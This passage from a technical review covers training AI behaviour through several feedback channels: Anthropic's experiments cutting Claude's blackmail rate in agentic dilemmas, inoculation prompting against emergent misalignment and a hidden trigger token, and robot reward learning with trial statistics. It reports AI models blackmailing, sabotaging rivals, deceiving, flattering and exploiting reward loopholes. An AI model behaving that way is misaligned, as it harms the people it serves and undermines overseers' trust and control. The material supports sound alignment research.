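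They then had Claude write new example answers with an additional instruction, for instance to consider its uncertainty, avoid deception and leave final decisions to people. They removed the instruction before training the model on the answers. In these answers, Claude also declined the unethical option, but it discussed ethical reasons more often. Training on the best set reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. A repeat with 8,000 examples in each set gave similar results for the sets tested, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

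Claude wrote both sets of answers, so using a model's own answers is not enough for supervised fine-tuning to generalize well. The explanations seem to have helped, but the added instruction could also have changed what the assistant did. In one published excerpt, the assistant plans to document the problem, state its objections and use proper channels, so the model has alternatives to copy as well as reasons.

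### Advice to someone else

The best examples looked much less like the test. In them, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and Claude explains what the user should do and why. Claude doesn't face a dilemma itself or use any tools.

| Training examples | Size | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, refusals only | 30 million tokens | 15% |
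| Dilemmas like the test, better reasoning | about 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| Dilemmas like the test, better reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on the advice matched the test results of training on the largest set of test-like dilemmas, with one twenty-eighth of the data. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which looks for a wider range of bad behaviour. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of models trained on the smaller and larger sets of dilemmas. The researchers write that training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on the separate audit measures.

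Anthropic saw a similar pattern in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on dilemmas like those in the test and almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Training on cases like those in a test can therefore remove the misbehavior that the test detects while leaving much of the underlying problem.

If every example shows an AI refusing to sabotage a rival system, a model can learn to refuse only in similar scenes. Advice on a copyright dispute and advice on a family quarrel have little in common except the reasoning, so a model trained on both has fewer surface features to rely on. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it separately from the effect of answer quality.

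### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also tried teaching Claude about its intended character before giving it examples of conversations. They used language models to write fictional stories about AIs that behave well and documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Training the model on a large set of these texts, in the same way it had learned from ordinary writing, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures come from a model at an earlier stage of training, so they are not comparable with the 22% and 3% in the earlier experiments.

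Many of the stories narrated how a character thought through an ordinary difficult conversation. They weren't about blackmail or similar tests. Adding about 12,000 such stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the characters' reasoning was essential or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked.

The form of the text also affected how well models learned facts. The researchers turned documents about Claude into conversations in which a user asks about its values and the assistant gives the same information. Models trained on the documents recalled the facts better and made up fewer false ones than models trained on the conversations. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. One possible explanation is that models learn from documents as information about the world, but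 learn from conversations partly as examples of how an assistant talks. Conversations full of unfamiliar facts could then teach them that assistants make things up.

Some of the original problem came from a gap in the training. At the time of Claude 4, most of Anthropic's training in harmless behaviour used ordinary conversations without tools, while the dilemmas involved an AI that could act. The team added descriptions of tools and more varied background instructions to some of its reinforcement learning exercises but kept the users' messages the same. Misbehaviour on the dilemmas fell faster during training with these additions, even though the tools were never useful for the task.

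The improvements from documents and high-quality examples also lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmless behaviour. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, which suggests that they had not fully adopted the character in the documents.

A later statement from Anthropic is less optimistic. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is the team's assessment of its experience, not a test of the methods in *Teaching Claude Why*. It is compatible with the earlier results, since some fixes in those experiments also worked only on cases similar to their training examples, and the successes were shown only in a limited set of tests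 on particular models.

Training aimed at measured failures can still generalize beyond the tests it targets. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy, and tried to improve scores on several safety benchmarks at once. The strongest methods also reduced the problems on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer audits and in larger models. Targeting several benchmarks may have made it harder for a narrow trick to succeed.

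### Rewriting an answer

People can also teach a model by editing a draft or explaining in writing what is wrong with it. Producing the advice examples included a controlled test of a similar method. Claude drafted an answer, reviewed the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution, and rewrote the answer to follow that part more closely. The final model was trained on the rewritten answer.

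When the researchers skipped this rewriting step, misbehaviour on the test was 19%, compared with about 1% when they included it. Skipping a different step, in which Claude improved the user's question, raised misbehaviour only to 2%, a difference that could be due to chance. The quality of the answers therefore mattered much more than the quality of the questions.

The model learned from the edited answers without seeing the drafts or the reviewer's comments. Including the drafts in training could show which parts the editor changed. In the booking example, an edit that changes only "confirmed" to "failed" would show that the apology was not the problem. But an edit doesn't show why the editor made it. The editor might object to the lie or only to the falsely cheerful tone, and could explain which in a written critique.

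The editor in this experiment was also a language model with a detailed document to follow. A person editing for their own use might shorten the answer, add a personal turn of phrase or fix only the first mistake they notice. The nineteenfold improvement is therefore weak evidence of what a model would learn from users' edits. The experiment also didn't test whether the model would have learned the same lesson from comparing the draft with the rewritten answer.

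### Naming what the model should not learn

The explanations in *Teaching Claude Why* changed the example answers. Inoculation prompting leaves the answers unchanged and adds an instruction before them. It is useful when the examples teach something desirable along with something undesirable.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on correct answers to school mathematics questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals, even for unrelated questions. The researchers repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every example. When they removed the instruction for testing, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without capitals.

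In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Ordinary training produced a model that used Spanish about 60% of the time. When only the Spanish half included the Spanish instruction, the model learned to answer in French.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making a trait less surprising. For a single choice of token, training raises the model's internal score for the example's token in proportion to

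push = 1 − p

where p is the probability the model already gives it. Suppose that a model starts its answer in Spanish 0.1% of the time, but 95% of the time when told to use Spanish. The push towards Spanish is then 0.999 without the instruction and 0.05 with it, about twenty times smaller. Capital letters remain just as surprising, so the model still learns them.

The same method can limit a much broader change called emergent misalignment. Models trained on code with hidden security flaws can start behaving badly in unrelated conversations. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of the training examples. The resulting models still wrote insecure code when tested without the instruction, but they misbehaved much less elsewhere.

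The instruction also worked for two other sets of training data, one with examples of cheating on tasks and the other with examples of odd but harmless tastes, such as enjoying out-of-tune recorder solos. The researchers suspect that all three sets seem to imply a bad character, and that the instruction explains the examples, so the model has less reason to change its behaviour in general. This fits an earlier finding that insecure code caused less misbehaviour when the request gave an educational reason for writing it.

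The meaning of the added instruction mattered, not just its presence. Telling the model that its code often contains a subtle error prevented the broader misbehaviour, but telling it in very similar words that users often ask for code did not. The researchers also taught a model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" writes in Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after the model had learned them.

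A developer may be able to prevent a model's bad behavior without knowing exactly what triggers it. In one dataset, the prompts for 6,000 insecure code examples contained a special marker and the prompts for 6,000 secure ones did not, so the model learned to misbehave whenever it saw the marker. Training it with an instruction that it was evil only when the prompt contained "an unusual token" largely prevented this, although the instruction didn't name the marker. Instructions that mentioned no trigger were much less effective, so the developer still has to know what kind of trigger to describe.

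A second paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), gives a simple mathematical account of when the method should work. The training signal rewards a certain level of each trait, and the instruction should bring the unwanted trait close to that level before training starts. Suppose the examples reward a level of 1, on a scale from 0 to 1, for both correctness and flattery. If the instruction raises flattery to 1 and correctness starts at 0.4, training can still raise correctness by 0.6, but the examples don't reward any further increase in flattery.

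But once the instruction is gone, the model still has to use what it learned. If 80% of the improvement carries over, correctness rises by 0.48 in ordinary use. If only 10% carries over, it rises by 0.06, and the instruction has blocked the useful lesson along with the harmful one. Tan and colleagues saw a partial case of this in GPT-4.1, where the instruction about Spanish also weakened the learning of capitals. The second paper keeps the instructions as simple as possible.

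Training examples can also have a stronger effect when the model does not expect the behaviour they show. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on examples of good behaviour reduced misbehaviour more when an instruction to pursue goals ruthlessly came before the examples. The instruction makes good behaviour less expected, so by the same reasoning training has to change the model more to produce it.

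Inoculation doesn't necessarily remove the unwanted trait. Some of Tan and colleagues' models behaved well under ordinary conditions but became broadly misaligned again when the test prompt included the sentence "You write insecure code", which had never appeared in training. A developer who tests only without such prompts could miss misaligned behaviour that a user's instructions might bring back.

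## Combining several channels

Inoculation prompting combines two channels, example answers and instructions. A second channel can correct errors in the first, if it doesn't share them, or it can cover situations the first one missed. Earlier sections gave examples of better coverage, such as adding remote-control recordings to hand-guided ones, or adding video of people handling new objects to robot data.

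### Two channels, one cue

Suppose a robot must identify which of two glasses is fragile and needs a gentle grip. It has one reward model trained on demonstrations and another trained on comparisons, and each picks the fragile glass in 80% of kitchens. Their mistakes may be unrelated, or they may coincide because both models always pick the glass on the left, which is the fragile one in 80% of kitchens.

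| | Unrelated mistakes | Same cue |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 80% |
| They disagree | 32% | 0% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 20% |

If the mistakes are unrelated, the models agree in 68 of 100 kitchens and are right in 64 of those, or 94%. A robot that assumes unrelated mistakes will be 94% sure whenever the models agree. If both models rely on position, the robot will be 94% sure in every kitchen but right in only 80%. A third channel with the same cue would raise its confidence to 98% and leave its accuracy at 80%.

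If the models make unrelated mistakes, the robot can ask for help whenever they disagree. But if they all rely on the same misleading cue, they make the same mistake, and the robot gets no warning. This could also happen with the three reward models that Christiano and colleagues trained. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about groups of language-model judges.

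Many methods for combining channels assume unrelated mistakes, because they multiply probabilities:

P(goal | demonstrations, comparisons) ∝ P(demonstrations | goal) × P(comparisons | goal) × P(goal)

This is correct only if, for a person with a given goal, a mistake in one channel doesn't make a mistake in the other more likely. Recording both channels in the same kitchen through the same camera can easily break that condition. Moving the glasses might then help more than adding a channel, since Larian and colleagues proved that in a single environment, even unlimited feedback of every kind can leave a reward ambiguous.

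### Six kinds of simulated feedback

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments. Six of the environments involved bodies that run, walk, hop or swim, three involved driving in traffic, and one was a sweeping task for a robot arm. A program produced all the feedback from recordings of agents at different stages of training.

| Feedback | What the program did |
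|---|---|
| Ratings | scored a clip from 1 to 10 according to its true reward |
| Comparisons | picked the clip with the higher true reward |
| Demonstrations | had a trained expert policy act from the clip's starting point |
| Corrections | paired a clip with an expert attempt that earned more |
| Descriptions | grouped similar moments and gave each group its average reward |
| Descriptive preferences | picked the better of two such groups |

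Each dataset contained 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps, or 10,000 groups of moments. The researchers trained a reward model on each kind of feedback, then used that model to train a policy with reinforcement learning.

Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally led to the best policies, but demonstrations did best in the swimming task. In three environments, some kinds of feedback produced policies as good as the expert. In others, policies trained on any learned reward did much worse than those trained on the true reward. Descriptions are also hard to use in practice, because few people could put a value on thousands of moments averaged together.

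The researchers then added random noise on a common scale. They added it to the recorded positions and actions for demonstrations, and to the scores or rewards behind the program's answers for the other kinds of feedback. Descriptions were the most robust to this noise. Moderate noise sometimes improved the final policy, especially with corrections, perhaps because it kept the reward model from overfitting to pairs that were almost equal.

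In the six movement tasks, most kinds of feedback produced rewards that correlated strongly with the true reward. Demonstrations and corrections did not, because they reflect what the expert policy does and depend on the true reward only indirectly. But this correlation was a poor predictor of how good the final policy would be. A simulated humanoid trained with rewards learned from demonstrations almost reached expert level despite their low correlation, while a four-legged walker trained with highly correlated rewards was mediocre. The demonstration rewards may have worked because the model had learned to distinguish expert movement from random movement, and a reward that rises as movement becomes more expert can guide training even if its values are wrong.

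To combine the six reward models, the researchers rescaled their predictions and averaged them. In HalfCheetah, a running task, the average did as well as the best single kind of feedback. In Walker2d, a walking task, it did no better than a typical single kind, and sometimes worse. They also tried giving more weight to the models that were more certain:

combined reward = Σ (rᵢ / σᵢ) / Σ (1 / σᵢ)

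where rᵢ is a model's prediction and σᵢ its uncertainty. If one model predicts 1 with an uncertainty of 0.5 and another predicts −1 with an uncertainty of 2, the combined reward is (2 − 0.5) / (2 + 0.5) = 0.6. The more certain model dominates, which does harm if it is certain because of a spurious cue. The researchers acknowledge that their uncertainty estimates may have been poorly calibrated. Choosing channels may matter more than weighting them. In preliminary trials on the running task, every pair of feedback types that excluded corrections, the weakest type there, did better than either of its members alone.

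All of these teachers were programs that worked from the true reward or from policies trained on it. Their errors were random, with no systematic biases such as a joystick's tendency to favour straight lines or a person's preference for confident answers. The study therefore couldn't test whether one channel might offset another's bias, which is the best reason for combining them, or the danger of a shared bias. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) lists other influences on real feedback that the simulation left out, including the person's knowledge and personality and the effort each kind of feedback takes.

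### One reward model for all channels

Averaging reward models also causes problems, because separately trained models can differ in scale and in the parts of the reward that the feedback leaves undetermined. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) trained a single reward model on simulated demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops, with a separate probability formula for each channel. The single model clearly outperformed averaging in every environment where they compared the two.

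Combining channels worked better than using a single one partly because it provided more feedback. When the researchers fixed the total amount of feedback, combinations still matched or beat the best single channel in tasks with continuous movement. But in simple grid worlds, getting all the feedback from one informative channel often worked better than dividing it among several.

They also made individual channels less reliable than the learner assumed. In two of the grid worlds, the combined learner kept at least 90% of its performance when comparisons, ratings or stops were unreliable, while some learners with only one channel kept as little as 10%. But unreliable demonstrations cut the combined learner to between 38% and 50% of its normal performance, about the same as when all four channels were unreliable.

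In these grid worlds, the learner received only one demonstration, along with 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. A demonstration can outweigh many other signals because it counts as a choice of the best action at every step, and the learner treated it as more reliable than it was. This is a strong argument for estimating β separately for each channel.

### Demonstrations followed by comparisons

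Training can also use channels one after another. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) first trained an agent to imitate a few games played by an expert. The agent then practised while a reward model learned from up to 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips. In most runs, a program made the comparisons using the game score. The demonstrations stayed in the agent's memory, and training continued to favour the expert's actions.

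Combining demonstrations with only about 1,000 comparisons beat imitation alone in seven of nine games. Demonstrations helped most in games where an untrained agent rarely achieves anything. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent made no progress with comparisons alone, presumably because the early clips contained so little worth preferring. Demonstrations took the agent to situations where it could learn from comparisons.

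Demonstrations could also hold the agent back. In the racing game Enduro, the expert averaged 641 points. Agents that learned from comparisons alone scored about 1,600, while those that also had demonstrations scored about 1,200. Gradually reducing the pressure to imitate improved the results in Enduro but worsened them in Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent still needed the expert's example.

In some runs, the program also labelled every demonstration clip as better than a clip of the agent's early play. These automatic labels helped in games that are hard to explore, but hurt performance in Breakout, where the expert never used the best strategy of tunnelling through the wall and bouncing the ball around behind it.

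When people made the comparisons, the agents did clearly worse in three games. In Montezuma's Revenge, people marked down clips in which the character died, although the game doesn't deduct points for this, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, people cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit after the restart. These agents had also learned from demonstrations, but that didn't cancel the bias in the comparisons.

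As in the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, comparisons had to continue throughout training. When Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents on finished reward models without further comparisons, the agents found loopholes in three games, and their predicted reward rose while their scores collapsed. With ongoing comparisons, the annotator could see the loopholes in the clips and reject them.

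Combining channels can create a new spurious cue if the data reveals which channel it came from. The researchers blacked out the on-screen score so that the agent couldn't read it, but they accidentally did this slightly differently in the demonstrations than in the agent's own play. This reduced scores to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations. The agent may have treated the demonstrations and its own play as different situations, like a robot that sorts eggs only when human hands are in view.

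### Choosing questions after a demonstration

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, give a mathematical reason for starting with demonstrations. A demonstration carries the same information whenever the person gives it. But a robot that has already seen it can choose comparisons that address what it left open, so the total

information from the demonstration + information from the answers, given the demonstration

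should be at least as large as in the reverse order.

The argument is sound for a single question. For a series of questions, it holds only if picking the best next question each time leads to the best series, which isn't guaranteed. It also depends on the person giving the same demonstration later, although someone who has just watched the robot fail might show the task more carefully. In simulations of four tasks, with one perfect demonstration and 15 comparisons, starting with the demonstration was consistently but only slightly better.

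The quality of the demonstrations can matter more than the order in which demonstrations and comparisons are used. In a simulated reaching task where good demonstrations are difficult to give, the robot learned more slowly when it started with three demonstrations than when it started with one. The poor demonstrations made it confident about the wrong reward, and the comparisons first had to correct this.

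Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. They trained it once with five demonstrations, steering with a keyboard, and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers had chosen these amounts so that a simulated learner would do about equally well either way.

The robot that learned only from demonstrations often didn't even reach for the goal, because its reward put too much weight on avoiding the block. In one test, the block was closer to the robot than in training, so the penalty for passing it outweighed the reward for reaching the goal. The robot that also learned from comparisons had this problem much less, and participants judged it significantly better at the task. With a comparison, a person can show directly how much avoiding the block matters relative to reaching the goal. But many participants also struggled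 with the keyboard controls, so it's unclear from the study how much of the problem came from information missing from the demonstrations and how much from errors introduced by the controls.

Ghosal and colleagues found that an unreliable teacher's comparisons can be more informative than the same teacher's demonstrations. This is compatible with Bıyık and colleagues' result, which concerns the order in which to use the two channels when the robot will get both. Ghosal and colleagues' finding applies to the choice between them, which a person with only ten minutes to spare may have to make.

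### Demonstrations, corrections and comparisons together

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey turn everything a person does into comparisons. The robot makes slightly bent copies of a demonstrated path and learns to score the original higher. It learns to score a correction higher than both the movement it replaced and bent copies of the correction. The training objective adds the errors from the three channels:

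total loss = demonstration loss + correction loss + comparison loss

The number of copies determines how much each channel counts, and the researchers gave all three equal importance.

In one test of combined feedback, 15 simulated people taught a robot arm to carry a cup, either close to a table or without passing over a laptop. Each robot received six pieces of feedback. Two pieces of each of the three kinds led to better paths than six of one kind or three each of two kinds. The mixture of all three also did about as well as an older method that was given in advance the features that could matter.

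Training on the bent copies can teach the robot to prefer a distorted path. For example, the robot's controls might drag every demonstrated path 1 centimetre towards the robot. A copy that happens to lie 1 centimetre further out is then the path the person wanted, yet the method trains the robot to score it lower. If the person later compares the two paths and picks the outer one, that answer helps correct the error, but it may be outweighed by the training on all the copies.

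### What each order can lock in

Mehta and Losey collect demonstrations first, then corrections, then comparisons. Because their objective adds up the feedback, the same data in a different order should produce nearly the same reward. The order still matters because it affects what the robot does while feedback is being collected, and people can correct or compare only the behavior it shows them.

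| Order | What it can fix | What it can lock in |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, then comparisons | early attempts too poor to compare | the demonstrator's habits, if training keeps favouring imitation |
| Comparisons, then demonstrations | behaviour the learner never tried by itself | little, but early questions may be wasted |
| Demonstrations, corrections, then comparisons | the robot's own mistakes, before anyone compares whole attempts | side effects of clumsy pushes, if no later comparison exposes them |
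| All comparisons before the policy trains | the need for people to stay available | loopholes that appear only during training |

Bıyık and colleagues tested the first two orders against each other. The rest of the table is inference from how the methods work.

Developers of language models also usually start with demonstrations, which are example answers, and then move on to comparisons. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) notes that this works well in practice but offers no obvious way to use bad examples or rankings of the demonstrations.

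The examples also affect how much harm a bias in the comparisons can do. In the earlier sycophancy calculation, the comparisons raised the share of agreeing answers from 30% to 76% at c = 0.2. If fine-tuning on honest answers had first lowered that share to 5%, the same comparisons would have raised it only to 29%. Likewise, if the examples make a desirable kind of answer equally rare, an equally strong preference for it will raise its share only to 29%.

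## Testing whether the channel caused the error

When a robot has learned from demonstrations, corrections and comparisons, its behaviour doesn't show which of them caused a mistake. The most direct way to find out is to retrain it with only one channel changed. This is difficult because changing the channel usually also changes the amount of data, the teacher's skill and the training method.

### Changing only the channel

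A clean experiment gives every teacher the same written goal, such as "take the red cup". Each teacher uses every channel, and the order varies between teachers because people improve with practice. The objects start from marked positions, and every channel covers the same list of scenes. Each channel's data then trains a separate copy of the same starting model, with the same inputs and settings. Finally, a tester who doesn't know which policy is running tries each one in the same scenes.

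Li and colleagues came close to this in their comparison of three devices, although the result may depend on their single demonstrator's habits. To choose which saved version of each policy to test, they tried the last five in familiar situations and kept the best. This treated the devices equally, but it couldn't screen out a policy that relied on a spurious cue. Choosing on the final test scenes would bias the result, as *Physical AI* (2026) warns. A separate set of unfamiliar scenes, used only for choosing, avoids both problems.

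Keeping the learner the same is harder when one channel consists of preference comparisons. Behavioural cloning could copy the preferred attempt, but it would ignore the rejected one. Most researchers therefore use a reward model and reinforcement learning, which changes the training method along with the channel. *Physical AI* distinguishes comparisons that isolate one component from comparisons of complete systems. A comparison of complete systems can help an engineer choose between them, but it can't show which component made the difference.

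### Equal hours, equal examples or equal information

At the collection speeds given earlier, one person can produce about 214 filmed demonstrations or 38 remote-control ones in an hour. They could also make 900 comparisons, at 4 seconds each. An experiment that gives each channel the same number of hours would use these unequal amounts, and its result would help someone with a fixed staff budget. Matching the number of examples instead would mean using 38 of each, which tests how much a learner gets from a single recording or answer.

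To match channels by information, we have to measure how far the feedback narrows down the possible goals. A comparison carries at most 1 bit, while a demonstration that picks one of 1,024 equally likely paths could carry 10 bits. But only information about the goal matters. If the red cup is always on the left, even a thousand demonstrations can't show whether the teacher cares about colour or position. If two channels carry the same amount of relevant information and still produce different policies, the cause must be something other than the amount, such as distortion or the way training uses the data.

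The choice of matching rule can reverse a result. Larian and colleagues found that demonstrations narrowed down the reward more than comparisons did when feedback was scarce, but less when it was unlimited.

### What else changes with the channel

Data diversity is the most common confound, as in Ma and colleagues' comparison of video and robot data. Researchers could separate the effect of the channel from the effect of diversity by filming people in the same rooms and with the same objects as in the robot recordings.

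Teachers' skill also differs between channels. Researchers can give people equal practice with each device or let them practise until they perform equally well with each. With equal practice, the comparison still reflects how hard each device is to use. Training people to the same level of performance removes much of that effect.

The labels may also come from different sources. Ma and colleagues used recorded actions for robots but estimated people's actions from hand tracking. Engineers could measure the effect by filming the robot, estimating its actions from the film and training a second policy on the estimates. A similar problem arises for language models when people judge one format and a separate model judges the other.

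The evaluation can also favour one channel, as it favoured comparisons in the study by Bansal and colleagues. The final test should therefore use a measure that doesn't resemble any of the channels, such as which cup the robot lifted.

### The red-cup experiment

Suppose a red, a blue and a green cup stand in a row. In training, the red cup is always on the left, while the other two swap places. Sixteen people teach a robot to take the red cup, and each person's guidance trains a separate policy for each of five groups.

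| Group | Guidance | Training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hand guidance | Behavioural cloning |
| 2 | Joystick | Behavioural cloning |
| 3 | Joystick | Reward model, then reinforcement learning |
| 4 | Comparisons | Reward model, then reinforcement learning |
| 5 | Joystick, with the instruction "take the red cup" | Behavioural cloning |

Groups 1 and 2 differ only in the device, groups 2 and 3 only in the training method, groups 3 and 4 only in the channel, and groups 2 and 5 only in the instruction. Only the recordings in group 5 include an instruction, because otherwise every group would receive the goal in words.

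The starting model can already lift any cup from any of the three places, so a failure is unlikely to come from an unfamiliar movement. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* took the same precaution in its coffee-making test. To balance out any initial preference the model has for red objects or the left side, half the teachers work with the target cup on the right, and half of each group teach "blue" instead of "red". The rest of this example describes only the version with the red cup on the left.

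In the test, the red cup stands in the middle or on the right, and another cup takes its place on the left. The evaluator records the first cup that the robot lifts:

- the red cup, which the teacher intended
- the left-hand cup, which fits the spurious cue
- anything else, such as taking the third cup, dropping a cup or stopping.

The third outcome counts as incompetent failure, but the evaluator should note how often the robot takes the third cup, because a robot that chooses at random will take it about as often as the left-hand cup.

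The table shows invented results for two policies.

| | Red cup | Left-hand cup | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Policy B | 50% | 5% | 45% |

Policies A and B have the same success rate, but A often pursues the wrong goal skilfully, while B mostly has trouble handling cups. Real policies can differ just as much, as SmolVLA and π0 did in the swapped-viewpoint tests by Gerigk and colleagues.

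Without a test on the rearranged cups, all the policies might look excellent. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) concludes that reported scores above 90% on the standard LIBERO tests largely reflect mappings memorised from the training set.

Colour and position always coincide in training, so the recordings and comparisons fit both goals equally well. A difference between groups 1 to 4 would show which cue policies tend to learn from each kind of data, not how well each channel can convey colour. The instruction in group 5 names the colour, but it is the same in every recording, so a policy can fit the data without using it. The instruction helps only if the starting model already connects "red" with the colour and training preserves that connection.

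A second version of the experiment should therefore put the red cup elsewhere in 10% of the training scenes. If all the groups learn to take the red cup, the original problem was coverage. If only the joystick groups keep taking the left-hand cup, the joystick may be distorting the guidance, for example because people can't easily steer right with it.

A similar experiment could train a language model on data in which the correct answer is always the longer one. The test questions would need only short answers, and the evaluator would record short correct answers, long wrong answers and other failures separately.

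### How many trials are enough

A policy that succeeds in 15 of 20 trials has an observed success rate of 75%, but its true rate could be quite different. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, recommends the Wilson interval for k successes in n trials:

(2k + z² ± z√(4k(1 − k/n) + z²)) / (2(n + z²))

With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, this gives an interval of 53% to 89%. It takes about 100 trials to be sure the interval extends no more than 10 percentage points either way.

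Comparing two policies takes more trials because both rates are uncertain. For true rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the number of trials per policy is approximately

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80% power.

| True rates | Trials per policy |
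|---|---|
| 75% and 70% | about 1,250 |
| 70% and 60% | about 356 |
| 75% and 55% | about 90 |
| 45% and 5% | about 18 |

The first row matches the success rates Li and colleagues reported for mixed and hand-guided demonstrations with the glass, each from 20 trials. The last row matches the left-hand-cup choices of the two invented policies. Counting wrong-cup choices could therefore separate the two policies in about 20 trials each, whereas comparing their success rates would not separate them however many trials were run.

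A count of zero also leaves the true rate uncertain. If a policy never takes the left-hand cup in 20 trials, its true rate of taking that cup could still be as high as 13.9%, based on the one-sided 95% bound in *Physical AI*.

Testing the policies in matching scenes can reduce the number of trials needed. McNemar's test uses only the scenes where one policy succeeds and the other fails, because the others don't show which is better. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference in success rate if the policies' outcomes differ in 30% of scenes. On average, the better policy alone would succeed in 14 of those pairs, and the worse one alone in 3.

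### Many trials of one policy

These calculations treat every trial as independent, but trials of the same trained policy are not independent evidence about a channel. Another training run on the same data could produce a policy that uses a different cue, as happened with π0.5 in Gerigk and colleagues' experiments.

The number of independent trials that a set of results is worth is roughly

(policies × trials per policy) / (1 + (trials per policy − 1) × ρ)

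where ρ is the correlation between two trials of the same policy. If ρ is 0.5, 160 trials of one policy are worth about 2 independent trials. Ten trials of each of 16 policies are worth about 29.

In the red-cup experiment, each group has 16 policies, one per teacher. To detect a gap as large as 45% versus 5% while correcting for the four planned comparisons, each group needs the equivalent of about 25 independent trials, so ten trials per policy should be enough. That makes 800 trials for the five groups, or just over 13 hours at one minute each. Adding the version with 10% rearranged scenes would double the number of trials, but the experiment would still be far too small to detect a difference of 5 points. Separating differences between teachers from differences between training runs would also require several runs per teacher.

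### Running the trials fairly

Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, recommend writing detailed success criteria before testing begins. Three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then knock the cup over while putting it down. Two considered this a failure and one a success. They also advise having one person write the criteria and another apply them, which makes ambiguous wording easier to notice.

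They also advise against having demonstrators evaluate the policies, because demonstrators know how to arrange a scene so that the robot succeeds. This matters even more in a channel experiment, where a demonstrator who disliked the joystick might unintentionally set up harder scenes for the policies trained on joystick demonstrations.

If evaluators test one policy on Monday and another on Tuesday, a difference in results may come from the lighting, the camera position or anything else that changed overnight. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), evaluators tested all the policies from one starting arrangement before moving to the next, in random order and without knowing which policy was which. They put the objects back with the help of an image of the desired scene, laid over the live camera picture. Other people rechecked about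 27% of nearly 2,700 real-world trials and disagreed about success in 2.31% of them. Errors at that rate would hardly affect a 20-point difference between policies but could matter for a 5-point one.

The same paper warns against treating overlapping confidence intervals as proof that two policies are equally good. For example, 75 successes in 100 trials give an interval of 66% to 82%, and 60 successes give 50% to 69%. The intervals overlap, but a direct test finds a significant difference (p = 0.02). Testing many pairs of policies creates the opposite risk, finding a difference where none exists. Five channels form ten pairs, so a standard correction tests each pair at the 0.5% level instead of 5%.

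Running more trials and testing again after finding no significant difference makes a false alarm more likely. Checking an ordinary 5% test at five evenly spaced points raises the chance of one to about 14%. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test for success-or-failure results that allows evaluators to check after every trial. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier tests of this kind.

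Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended the idea to partial credit. Their test keeps a running measure of evidence, which starts at 1 and changes after each pair of trials:

new evidence = old evidence × (1 + ξ × (score of policy 1 − score of policy 2))

Scores run from 0 to 1, and ξ controls how strongly each result counts. With ξ = 0.5, a pair in which only policy 1 succeeds multiplies the evidence by 1.5, and the opposite result halves it. The evaluator can declare policy 1 better once the evidence reaches 20, as it would after eight wins in a row. If policy 1 is no better, the evidence doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The method needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests that fix the number of trials in advance.

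In the red-cup experiment, the evaluator should score progress towards each cup separately. If the robot earns partial credit for reaching, grasping and lifting any cup, a policy that skilfully takes the wrong cup will score almost as well as one that takes the right cup.

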